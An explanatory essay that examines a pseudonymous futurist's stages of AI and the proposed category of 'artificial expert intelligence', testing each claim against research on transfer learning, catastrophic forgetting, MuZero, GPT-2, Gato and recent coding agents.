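# Yuli-Ban's stages of AI and the idea of "artificial expert intelligence"

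## Which stages of AI did Yuli-Ban first propose?

Yuli-Ban is a pseudonymous writer on technology and the future who has posted since the mid-2010s on Reddit, the forum of Future Timeline (a website about the future of technology) and LessWrong (a discussion site where AI is a main subject). The recurring idea in these posts is that a distinct kind of AI lies between programs that do one job and a program that could do any job. Yuli-Ban claims no expertise, and in a later LessWrong essay, *The case for artificial expert intelligence (AXI)*, denied being even an amateur and warned that the whole argument might be fundamentally wrong.

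Popular writing usually sorts AI into three kinds. Narrow AI (ANI) is built or trained for one task or a small group of tasks. General AI (AGI) can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence (ASI) has abilities that exceed those of any human. AGI is the least settled of the three terms. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that people who talk about AGI often disagree on its definition, and ask whether humans are truly general.

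Yuli-Ban reports becoming concerned in about 2015 about the gap between narrow and general AI. On the strict view, a program that does several things is only a bundle of narrow programs, so nothing exists between a system that does one thing and a system that does everything. Yuli-Ban first called the missing kind "less-narrow AI", an informal name for AI more general than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but less general than HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

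### The five stages of 2017

Yuli-Ban's first full scheme appeared on 13 February 2017 in *Types of Artificial Intelligence* (Yuli-Ban, 2017), a guest piece on the Future Timeline blog. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, "weak AI" usually means narrow AI and "strong AI" means general AI, though some academics reserve "strong AI" for conscious programs. Yuli-Ban instead treated weak/strong and narrow/general as separate distinctions, combined them to make four stages, and placed superintelligence above them.

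| Stage | Defining ability | Example in 2017 | Techniques thought necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak narrow AI | Does one thing well; improves only when a programmer updates it | Pocket calculator, routines in an operating system | "Simple" computation |
| Strong narrow AI | Does one thing well and learns to do it better | Siri, Alexa, Watson, game-playing programs | Machine learning, individual neural networks |
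| Weak general AI | Learns many things, including some it was not programmed to learn, and reuses them on new tasks; cannot meaningfully improve its own design | DeepMind's systems | Deep unsupervised reinforcement learning; "differentiable spiked recurrent progressive" neural networks |
| Strong general AI | Learns anything; matches a healthy human intellectually | None yet | All of these, plus embodied cognition, "meta" neural networks and a "master" neural network |
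| Super AI | Exceeds any human intellectually | None yet | All of these, plus recursive self-improvement |

The technique column is the weakest part. Yuli-Ban described the ingredients of weak general AI as buzzwords and never explained what a "meta" or a "master" network would be. The column is better read as a layperson's list of techniques that sounded promising in early 2017 than as a design.

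The names also suggest more consistency than the definitions support, because "strong" has two meanings. Strong narrow AI differs from weak narrow AI in that it can learn. Weak general AI can already learn, so "strong" general AI means a system that has reached human level. Since each stage has a different test, we can infer little from a system's stage about how far it is from the next one. Yuli-Ban allowed for this at one point, calling the distance from weak to strong general AI "vast" and comparing weak general AI to a worm or a mouse. But in the same essay, Yuli-Ban also treated weak general AI as a sign that strong general AI is close, with only power and training missing.

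Yuli-Ban put a dollar-store calculator on the bottom rung and defended the choice by citing the AI effect. This is people's habit of no longer calling a technique "AI" once it works, and calling it a tree search, a classifier or plain statistics instead. Yuli-Ban argued that calculation is the lowest tier of artificial intelligence in the way that a firing synapse is the lowest tier of biological intelligence. But the AI effect only explains why people stop using the word, and doesn't show that a calculator deserved it to begin with. In the later LessWrong essay, Yuli-Ban partly conceded the point, granting that much of what is called narrow AI belongs to data science and keeping the label for convenience.

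Yuli-Ban thought strong general AI needed a body. A cook who had never tasted food could not be a great cook, and a mind without senses would lack most of what humans take for granted. With enough bodies, a system might gather the necessary experience in a week rather than a lifetime. Yuli-Ban also expected strong general AI to be sapient, but had dropped this condition by early 2026. *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto-AGI* allowed that the first general AI could have no inner life.

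### Cakes and brownies

The border between strong narrow and weak general AI matters most for the idea of an intermediate AI, and the essay offers a test for it. A virtual assistant that can write its own cake recipe, working out the steps instead of copying them from the internet, is asked for a brownie recipe. If it must relearn everything from the beginning, it is strong narrow AI, but if it adapts what it worked out for cakes, it is weak general AI. Yuli-Ban chose two similar foods because making them takes the same skills but some different steps.

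Researchers call this transfer, and they were already measuring it before the essay appeared. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, a DeepMind paper that came out eight months earlier, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) trained networks on the video game Pong and then on altered versions of it, such as one with the picture flipped left to right. When the picture was flipped, the network reused the layers that detect the ball and the paddle but had to relearn most of the layer that turns their positions into moves. This is very close to the brownie case, and it falls on neither side of Yuli-Ban's line because the network reused part of what it had learned and relearned the rest.

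The Pong experiments also show that the test is too easy to pass. The standard method at the time was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained network on a new task. A fully fine-tuned network's average score over the course of training was 181% of that of a network trained from scratch. As the brownie test is worded, ordinary fine-tuning would therefore already count as weak general AI. But fine-tuning does not keep the old skill, because the new training overwrites it, and elsewhere in the essay Yuli-Ban made recall of earlier learning a condition of weak general AI. The test would be better if it included a second request for the cake after the brownies.

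The test also doesn't check for breadth. The definition requires a wide range of abilities, but an assistant that could transfer its skill from one baked good to any other, and do nothing else, would pass. Yuli-Ban later gave that sort of system its own category, artificial expert intelligence.

### Had DeepMind reached weak general AI?

Yuli-Ban's boldest claim is that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had just crossed this border. According to Yuli-Ban, its learning algorithm could already master many tasks but could not retain what it had learned, so it stayed in the strong narrow class until DeepMind began using the differentiable neural computer (DNC) "a couple months ago".

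*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2016) introduced the DNC. An ordinary neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The DNC adds a separate memory, a table of locations that a network called the controller reads from and writes to, much as a processor uses a computer's working memory. The controller can look up a location by its content, follow links that record the order of writing, or pick an unused location for something new. These operations are all differentiable, meaning that a small change in the weights makes a small, calculable change in the output, so the usual training method can train the controller to use its memory.

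Yuli-Ban thought DeepMind had "yet to show off the DNC in any meaningful way". By then the *Nature* paper had been out for four months, and *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) had described the results for general readers. One DNC averaged 3.8% errors on 20 types of artificial reading questions, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system trained on all 20 together. Other DNCs were trained on randomly generated networks of points, then tested without further training on a map of part of the London Underground. They followed a seven-step route correctly 98.8% of the time, but found the shortest route between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. They also worked out relations such as "maternal great uncle" in an invented family tree with 81.8% accuracy. Another DNC learned to rearrange numbered blocks on a small board. It stored several goals in memory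 and carried out whichever one the experimenters called for.

These results show reasoning over stored facts, but they don't show that the network can keep old skills while learning new ones. The memory table holds the particulars of the case at hand, such as the stations on this map. The skill of reading a map is stored in the controller's weights, which further training can overwrite, as in any other network. Graves and colleagues trained most of their DNCs on lessons of rising difficulty, and in some tasks performance on the earlier lessons got worse when all the examples came from the current one. They countered this with rehearsal, drawing 10% of the examples on the route-following, family-relation and block tasks from lessons the network had already passed. The reading questions avoided the problem because the network saw all 20 types mixed together from the start.

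No single DNC learned the whole range of tasks, either. The reading network took in words, the map networks coded triples of numbers, and the block-moving network a board. The DeepMind algorithm that Yuli-Ban praised for learning almost anything is similar. An algorithm can be general in the sense that an engineer can train it afresh for each of fifty games, even though each trained system plays only one. Confusing the algorithm's generality with that of the trained systems may be the more serious error in the classification, since the scheme is meant to sort systems by what they can do. The *Nature* paper makes modest claims, describing its experiments as "relatively small-scale synthetic tasks" and the continual gathering of knowledge as a hope for larger versions.

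A different DeepMind group had taken on the problem Yuli-Ban described. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, published their work in December 2016, two months before the essay. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old task when a network trains on a new one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and then makes the important ones harder to move. While the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

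L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value that weight had at the end of task A, Fᵢ is the estimate of its importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and the springs are stiffest for the weights estimated to matter most to task A.

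The group tested the method on sets of ten Atari games, which the agent played one after another, sometimes returning to earlier ones. They scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better), so a perfect total was 10. Without the springs, the agent never learned more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With them, it learned several, though it did not match ten networks trained separately. It also had help from a module that recognised which game was on, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate short-term store of recent play for each game.

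Yuli-Ban was therefore right about the defect in DeepMind's game-playing systems but wrong about the solution. Even the correct paper does not support the classification. The Atari experiment measured whether the agent could still play old games, not whether knowing them helped it learn a new one. The progressive networks of Rusu and colleagues come closer because they preserve old skills and use them for new tasks. They do this by freezing the network for each finished task and letting the next network draw on its features. But they grow with every task, and someone has to tell them which task they are facing. All of this work was also limited to a few families of video games, far short of a "wide swath" of abilities. DeepMind did not describe the problem as solved either. One month after the essay, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural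 Networks* that computer programs still could not learn "adaptively and in real time". In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the 2016 work and confirmed that the method reduces forgetting but slightly impairs the learning of new tasks. They still named forgetting as the main obstacle to continual learning.

### Would the first strong general AI be a superintelligence?

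Yuli-Ban merged the top two stages, arguing that the first strong general AI would also be the first superintelligence. Yuli-Ban imagined a rock with the equivalent of a human brain inside it. The rock would be as intelligent as a person but worse off, because it could not see, speak or move. By the same reasoning, a person is limited by having only one body, whereas an AI could have millions. Yuli-Ban concluded that a machine with the intellect of a human would already be superior to a human.

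The rock does show that intellect and the power to act are different things, but this is a problem for the argument because Yuli-Ban defined superintelligence by intellect. A million bodies would let a human-level mind do far more, but would not let it think anything a human could not. The first strong general AI would also start with only the bodies its makers had built.

The essay's own list of techniques is also evidence against merging strong general AI with super AI. In that list, super AI requires everything strong general AI does, plus recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. If recursive self-improvement is an additional requirement, a system could reach strong general AI without it, so the two stages are distinct.

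Speed supports Yuli-Ban's 2017 claim better than bodies do, and the phrase "the very nature of digital computing" may already have referred to speed. The early 2026 post explicitly distinguishes two kinds of superintelligence. Quantitative superintelligence is a mind at or slightly above human level that runs at superhuman speed, which Yuli-Ban considers inevitable for machines. Qualitative superintelligence is a mind of another order. The 2017 claim is plausible for the quantitative kind if the hardware is fast enough, but the first system of its type might not have such hardware. A human-level mind running a thousand times faster than a person would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, and would outdo any individual at work that can be done with enough time and patience. But in 2017 Yuli-Ban had described superintelligence as fundamentally different from Einstein or Euler, and extra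 time alone does not make an ordinary mathematician the equal of either.

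## What is artificial expert intelligence, and why a separate category?

By 2020 Yuli-Ban had replaced "less-narrow AI" with a more formal name, artificial expert intelligence (AXI), and argued for it in an essay on LessWrong. The examples indicate when the essay was written. Yuli-Ban discussed MuZero, a game-playing program DeepMind published in November 2019, and relied on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. The essay does not mention GPT-3, which OpenAI announced at the end of May 2020.

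Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers. Yuli-Ban observed that most of these networks nominally did one task, as narrow AI does, but could also learn a closely related task or one that grew directly out of the first. They seemed too general to count as narrow AI but far too limited to count as AGI. Yuli-Ban thought the lack of a name for them distorted discussion. Some people heard "increasingly generalised AI" and concluded that AGI was close, while others replied that the system in question was nothing like AGI and dismissed the whole subject as science fiction. Yuli-Ban hoped that naming this middle category would prevent both reactions and improve forecasts.

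Yuli-Ban drew this hypothesis from watching what GPT-2 could do, and did not expect the term to catch on.

### What does "expert" mean here?

Artificial expert intelligence (AXI) is AI that generalises across several or all of the related tasks within one class but is not general AI. Yuli-Ban had human experts in mind. An expert knows a small group of fields well and can explain how they relate, whereas a polymath knows everything and a weak student has only memorised a few equations for a test.

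Yuli-Ban admitted that the name could cause confusion with expert systems. These programs were most popular in the 1980s and apply if-then rules that programmers write after consulting human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Expert systems are narrow AI, but MYCIN fits Yuli-Ban's description better than GPT-2 in one respect, because it could display the rules that led to its conclusion, whereas GPT-2 could not reliably explain its output.

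A second source of confusion came later, when *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same name, abbreviated to AEI, for something else. The paper opens with a question from the Talmud about whether the better scholar is the one with broad knowledge of many subjects or the one with exceptional sharpness in a single subject. Its "expert" is the sharp scholar, while Yuli-Ban's is somewhere between the two, because AXI concerns how many related tasks a system can do and sets no standard for how well it does them.

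Nobody has established who coined Yuli-Ban's term. In the LessWrong essay, Yuli-Ban had forgotten where it came from. In *Artifical expert expanded narrow intelligence and proto-AGI*, written in early 2026, Yuli-Ban recalled that an unnamed person had suggested it in about 2018, and that the abbreviation appealed because it "sounds cyberpunk". No earlier Reddit post containing the term has turned up, so the 2018 date rests on Yuli-Ban's memory. Yuli-Ban also could not find a related post from 2017 or 2018 that had reportedly predicted people would keep mistaking the intermediate systems of the 2020s for AGI.

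### How the category moved

AXI differs from the "weak general AI" of Yuli-Ban's 2017 essay, which counted that stage as general AI that fell short of human level only in power and training. In 2020 Yuli-Ban placed AXI closer to narrow AI than to AGI and said that more power would not turn AXI into AGI. Yuli-Ban did not mention having changed position.

Yuli-Ban also lowered the entry requirement. In 2017, a system that had to relearn every task counted as narrow. In 2020, Yuli-Ban used MuZero as a leading example of AXI, despite believing that DeepMind had to retrain it for each game. The new category therefore includes systems from both sides of the old border between narrow and general AI.

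### One program for fifty games, or fifty programs?

Yuli-Ban described MuZero as "one network" that had mastered more than 50 games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a single method used to train many networks. MuZero starts without the rules of the game. It learns to turn what is on the board or screen into an internal summary, predict how each possible move would change that summary, and estimate how good the resulting position is. Before choosing a move, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

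DeepMind applied this method to 57 Atari games and to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), training a separate network for each game. On the median Atari game, MuZero beat random play by about 20 times as much as a human tester did. It also matched or beat AlphaZero, its predecessor, at all three board games. But the chess network could not play shogi, and nothing it had learned helped the shogi network. AlphaZero, which Yuli-Ban also counted as AXI because it "could play three different games", had a separate network for each game too.

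A better example already existed in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where Hessel, Soyer and colleagues trained a single network on all 57 Atari games at once. The main difficulty was that some games award points by the thousand and others one at a time, so a network that learns from raw scores concentrates on the high-scoring games. The group rescaled the scores so that each game had a similar influence on training. The network did slightly better than the human tester on the median game. This is far below MuZero's level, but the network fits the definition of AXI much more closely. The difference in scores also illustrates the point in *Does generality pay* that it is easier to build separate systems that each play one Atari game well than one system that plays them all well.

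### What could GPT-2 do?

GPT-2 is the stronger of Yuli-Ban's two main examples because a single trained network did all the tasks. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, using about eight million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) then tested it on other tasks without further training. They specified each task in the input text. To get a summary, for example, they gave the network a news article followed by "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") and let it continue.

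| Task | GPT-2's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers | Humans score about 89 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 71% correct | Guessing gives 50% |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations | 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations |
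| Summarising news articles | Barely better than three random sentences from the article | Specialised systems did clearly better |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30–50% for systems that could look things up |

The system could attempt many kinds of task, but it did most of them poorly. "Expert" is an odd word for a system that hardly did better than random sentences, although in question answering it equalled or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 example questions.

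Yuli-Ban went further and argued that a text generator could in theory do anything on a computer, since all digital data can take the form of text. But the same argument applies to a program that types random characters, which could also produce any song or picture given enough attempts. A useful system must be likely to produce a good one, and that depends on what it has learned. Yuli-Ban wrote that GPT-2 could not really play chess, for example, but in January 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander described a game against it in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*. The programmer Shawn Presser had first trained GPT-2 further on written records of chess games. Chess was possible for GPT-2 because moves can be written as text, but it needed the extra training to play.

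MuZero and GPT-2 thus fit two different ideas of AXI, which Yuli-Ban treated as one. At one point the essay describes AXI as capable of "generalized learning in narrow fields of tasks", which fits MuZero, a method that can learn many games. Elsewhere it describes AXI as a system that can already do the various tasks in its cluster, which fits GPT-2.

### The AGI fallacy

Yuli-Ban's practical reason for wanting the category was a mistake in forecasting that the essay calls the AGI fallacy. It has three steps:

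1. Task X is so hard that it needs Y, general AI.
2. Y is Z years away.
3. Therefore X is also about Z years away, and its arrival will mean that Y is arriving too.

Yuli-Ban set Z at 50 years for the sake of argument. The logic is mostly sound, because if X really needs general AI, X cannot come before it. The error is usually in step 1, where people assume that because no current program can do X, only a general one could. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this mistake about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that any program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

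The AGI fallacy leads people to rule out a technique's success beforehand. It is related to the AI effect, which leads people to belittle a technique after it has succeeded.

AI researchers seem to have been less prone than Yuli-Ban's account suggests to assume that every hard task had to wait for general AI. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, but the researchers expected it to master some tasks much sooner, such as translation by 2024 and high-school essays by 2026.

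Yuli-Ban's example was a five-minute video of a photorealistic person talking. Making one appears to need general AI because a system must invent the person, move the face and body naturally, write the words, produce the voice and keep everything consistent for five minutes. Yuli-Ban suggested that it might be fairly easy with the right tools, and that people would prepare for it if they expected it within five years but not if they expected it in 50.

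Five years was about right. Companies such as Synthesia were already selling videos of talking presenters in the early 2020s, but they based the presenters on footage of real actors. In October 2024 Cui, Li and colleagues published *Hallo2*, a method for animating a single portrait to match recorded speech for up to an hour. An image generator could supply the portrait, a language model the script and a voice generator the speech, so every part of Yuli-Ban's example was available. By 2026 artificial presenters were an ordinary commercial product, and some could hold live conversations. Yuli-Ban's worry about preparation was also reasonable. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call in which fraudsters faked the other participants.

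The example supports the diagnosis of the fallacy but gives little support to AXI. The 2024 solution was a chain of separate programs, the kind of "bundle" of narrow AIs that Yuli-Ban wanted to get beyond. Only the language model in the chain resembled AXI. Google's Veo 3 came closer in May 2025 by generating the person, the movement and the voice together, but its clips lasted eight seconds. People can avoid the AGI fallacy just by noticing that a hard task may break down into easier ones, without believing in an intermediate kind of AI.

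### Is the gap one of architecture?

In 2020 Yuli-Ban disliked the term "proto-AGI" because it implies that a system needs only more power and more tasks to become AGI. Yuli-Ban thought the real obstacle was "an architectural issue". In machine learning, an architecture is the design of a network, meaning its parts and how they connect. Yuli-Ban later adopted "proto-AGI" in a different sense.

In that sense, architecture does not separate AXI from narrow AI. Yuli-Ban put MuZero and GPT-2 in the same category, though their designs are very different. GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, a narrow task. OpenAI kept half of that design. Enlarging it and changing the training text let it attempt a dozen tasks, which moved it from narrow AI to AXI in Yuli-Ban's scheme.

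*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights, and was trained on far more text. GPT-2 had answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. GPT-3 answered 14.6% of them correctly, and 29.9% when the prompt included some worked examples. Yuli-Ban's warning against expecting progress from "more power and tasks" was badly timed, since language models improved over the next few years by getting larger and training on more text.

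The claim holds up better when it comes to retaining what a model learns. A model like GPT-3 can pick up a pattern from the examples in its prompt, but its weights stay fixed during use, so it loses the pattern when the prompt is gone. Making the network larger does not change this. If general AI must keep what it learns on the job, someone has to add a memory or a safe way to update the weights. That is a reason to doubt that scale alone is enough, but it concerns how people train and run a network as much as its architecture, and engineers may be able to add what is missing to an existing model.

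### Category or degree?

Critics can accept all these facts and still object to AXI as a category. The range of tasks a system can do increases smoothly from a calculator to a person, and the definition doesn't explain why AlphaZero qualified with three games but two would be too few. The number of tasks also depends on how one divides them. GPT-2 does one task if that task is predicting text, and dozens if translation and summarising count separately. The upper end of the range is uncertain too. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. If they are right, humans also generalise across a cluster of tasks without being fully general, and so fit the definition of AXI.

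The best reply available from the essay is that the term could be useful in practice. Settlements come in every size, but people still use words such as "town" and "city" because they help with planning. If "AXI" stopped people from assuming that a danger was 50 years away, it would be worth having even with a blurred border. This is a fair defence of having some term, but a weaker defence of "AXI", because planners need to know which tasks a system can do and how well, and a label that covers both MuZero and GPT-2 gives them little of that information.

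In the 2026 post, Yuli-Ban answered the objection more directly by comparing the arrival of AGI to a phase change. Liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at a definite temperature. Yuli-Ban argued that an AI might likewise improve for years and then change abruptly once it could correct its own errors and deal with unfamiliar situations. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives this idea some support by pointing out that certain important abilities are either present or absent. Its example is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, which even fairly simple systems have. However, a system can still approach a sharp threshold gradually, and one all-or-nothing ability does not prove that general intelligence is another.

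Even if the comparison with helium is right, it doesn't justify a separate category for AXI. An abrupt change at AGI would separate general AI from everything below it, which gives two categories rather than three. In the same way, helium just above the critical temperature is still ordinary liquid helium. By this reasoning AXI is part of narrow AI, as Yuli-Ban's alternative name for it in 2026, "expanded narrow" intelligence, also suggests.

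The lower border of AXI, which separates it from older narrow AI, needs its own test. One possible test, based on GPT-2, is whether a system can take on a new kind of task from an instruction or an example, with no change to its weights. GPT-2 could, though usually badly. Deep Blue could not, and neither could MuZero, which needed a new round of training for every game. This test would make AXI different in kind from older narrow AI without relying on a count of tasks, but it would exclude MuZero, one of the two systems Yuli-Ban chose to illustrate AXI.

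## Are Gato and today's models expert intelligence or proto-AGI?

MuZero needed a separate network for each game, and GPT-2 handled only text. But Gato, which DeepMind released on 12 May 2022, used a single network with the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm (Reed, Zolna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022).

Gato is a transformer trained, much like GPT-2, to predict the next token in a sequence. Its tokens are numbered units that represent words, patches of images, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints. Most of the training sequences were recordings of another program doing a task well. To set Gato a task, an operator gives it part of such a recording to continue. Gato had 1.2 billion weights, fewer than the largest GPT-2, because it had to run fast enough to control a robot arm in real time.

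### How good was Gato?

DeepMind counts 604 tasks for Gato, made up of 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight datasets of text and images. Gato scored above 50% on over 450 tasks, on a scale where random actions score 0% and an expert scores 100%. The expert was usually a specialised program that had learned one task by trial and error, and Gato learned by imitating these programs.

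The headline figure therefore doesn't support Yuli-Ban's later statement that Gato did many of its tasks at human level. Depending on the game, half of a specialised program's score may be well above or well below what a person achieves. On Atari, where a direct comparison with people was available, Gato equalled or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 games.

Gato also needed retraining for new tasks because it could take in only about a thousand tokens at once, too few to hold a useful demonstration of an unfamiliar task. Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on four tasks they had kept out of its training. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fine-tuned Gato beat networks trained only for the task on three of the four. The earlier training did not help on the fourth, the Atari game *Boxing*.

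Gato fits Yuli-Ban's definition of AXI better than MuZero does, because one network covered the whole cluster of tasks and some of its learning carried over to new ones. Gato also did more kinds of things than GPT-2, but GPT-2 could attempt a new kind of task from an instruction alone, and Gato could not do this with its control tasks.

### Yuli-Ban's changing verdicts

In *The case for artificial expert intelligence (AXI)*, Yuli-Ban rejected the word "proto-AGI" because it made general AI sound like a matter of more power and more tasks. But by August 2021 Yuli-Ban was using the word, in the title of a Future Timeline thread that called Google Pathways "a multipurpose proto-AGI in development". Google wanted Pathways to be one system that could do thousands of tasks, learn from text, images, sound and video together, and apply what it knew to new tasks. Another forum user wrote that this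 exactly matched the definition of proto-AGI used by Yuli-Ban and Starspawn0, a futurist whose writing Yuli-Ban often reposted. Yuli-Ban replied without disputing the definition.

Yuli-Ban gave two different answers on whether Gato was proto-AGI. In the Future Timeline forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Yuli-Ban called Gato very generalised but "still too small and weak" to be AGI or proto-AGI, and later agreed with another user that it was basically a less-narrow AI. On LessWrong, a discussion of *A Generalist Agent* was under way on the day DeepMind released the paper. Replying there to people debating whether Gato was AGI, Yuli-Ban, under the name Yuli_Ban, suggested that "proto-AGI" might be the better term. It is unclear which answer came first.

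The reasons also changed. "Too small and weak" implies that a bigger Gato would qualify, an idea Yuli-Ban had objected to in 2020. But elsewhere in the forum thread, Yuli-Ban argued that transformers learn once and then stop, so a system that learned continuously would need a new architecture. According to the LessWrong comment, Gato would need both greater size and "recursivity" to fully qualify.

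In a post on 5 January 2026, Yuli-Ban wrote that Gato was closer to proto-AGI than most leading models of that time, though still short of it. Yuli-Ban also wrote that Gato had no true successor.

Both statements are doubtful. Gato's advantage was the range of its outputs, since few chatbots can move a robot's joints. It was poor at conversation, and in one published sample it named Marseille as the capital of France. It could also use only about the last thousand tokens of context, and it mostly imitated recorded behaviour. A model from early 2026 could follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks and keep track of a long project. The post treats the ability to handle the unexpected as the mark of proto-AGI, and the newer models were closer by that standard.

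*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) also presents a plausible successor, GEA, a single model that controls robot arms, finds its way through buildings, plays video games and operates software. It succeeded in 83% of attempts to pick up objects in simulated homes it had not seen before. In a set of video games it reached 44% of the expert score, almost 20% better than earlier specialised models. The team found that a version trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from its mistakes, so they added practice by trial and error. The same network improved with this different kind of training, which is evidence that recovery from errors does not depend only on architecture.

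### General capability and general function

The 2026 post introduced a distinction between general capability and general function. A system has general capability if it can do many different tasks within what it was trained on. It has general function if it can handle new situations, correct its errors and keep learning without human help. Yuli-Ban placed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar models in the AXI stage because they had general capability but not general function. Yuli-Ban now used "proto-AGI" for the earliest systems with both.

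One example is a robot arm that picks widgets off a conveyor belt. If a widget falls and rolls under a table, a simple system reports an error or keeps grasping at air. A more advanced one might detect the problem and look for the widget, or call a worker. A system with general function would stop, work out where the widget had gone, plan how to get it back, retrieve it and resume work.

Yuli-Ban's other example is the supermarket clerk, whose job is already heavily automated. The scanner reads clean barcodes, while the clerk handles crushed tomatoes, missing barcodes and angry customers. Yuli-Ban concluded that machines take over tasks, but that almost no job title has disappeared in 70 years. Research by the economist James Bessen largely supports this. He found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator.

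These examples lead to Yuli-Ban's test for general AI, which is universal task automation. To pass, a system must be technically able to handle every task in every job, including unexpected events. It could still pass if laws barred it from some jobs. The test is much stricter than the usual definition of AGI, because no person could do every job. The result also depends on equipment as well as intelligence. A system that knows where the widget is but can't reach it would fail, even though a longer arm would not make it more intelligent.

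The distinction is useful because a system's wide range of abilities can make it harder to notice that it is unreliable. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comparing language models to his self-driving Tesla, which looked as if it could do everything but was still far from reliable. A car that needs a driver to watch the road constantly has not replaced the driver, even if it can perform many manoeuvres.

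Yuli-Ban expected this human supervision to end abruptly, as friction does in the comparison with superfluid helium. AI might automate 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks and still need people for the rest, but once it could deal with disorder, it would no longer need them at all.

In May 2022, in the same Future Timeline thread, Yuli-Ban reposted a passage in which Starspawn0 had made the case for gradual change. Starspawn0 argued that people do not have an endless list of contingency plans, so machines could absorb more and more methods until they handled surprises as well as the best human. LessWrong's entry *Narrow AI* also treats generality as a matter of degree and describes large language models as fairly general.

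Another weakness of the helium comparison is that physicists can measure whether helium flows without friction, but Yuli-Ban named no such test for AI short of trying it on every job. Yuli-Ban wrote that people would recognise the change only after it had happened, and that a transformer that took in every kind of data and learned continuously might still fail to make it "for some inexplicable reason". A critic could therefore always reply that the real change had yet to come.

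### Can coding models fix their own mistakes?

Yuli-Ban reported never having seen a coding program that could work in any language and fix its code without a human pointing out the mistake, and took this as evidence that current models lacked general function. The observation was already out of date in January 2026. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released in early 2025, run the code they write, read the error messages or failed tests, change the code and try again. They do this in all the common programming languages and need no human input after the initial request.

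By then, models could also work for hours without correction. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They kept to the contestants' limit of two 4.5-hour sessions, and no human corrected them.

Mathematics and code are favourable settings, though, because a model can detect mistakes from a contradiction or a failed test. Many mistakes produce no such signal. A program can pass all its tests and still do something the customer did not want, and a model dealing with an angry customer in a supermarket gets no error message when it responds badly. Yuli-Ban's point about disorder holds up better here than the specific claim about code.

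Running even a small business involves this kind of disorder. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, listed managing a profitable vending machine among the useful things Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. Yuli-Ban considers automation full only when no executive function needs a human, so by that standard such a model offers only partial automation.

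The argument about continual learning has held up best. Planned Obsolescence argued that agents beat human experts at one-off tasks but had lower success rates on long, open-ended projects because they still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Some researchers expected a quick solution. In December 2025, a forum user replied to Yuli-Ban in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* by quoting Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

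SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent for three-dimensional game worlds discussed in the same thread, shows how much of the problem had been solved by late 2025. After learning from human demonstrations, it could improve at unfamiliar games through its own play, with another model judging the results. DeepMind could then use the record of that play to train the next version. This removes the need for new human examples, but developers still have to run the training before the agent retains what it learned, whereas a worker who learns where the stockroom is can remember it right away.

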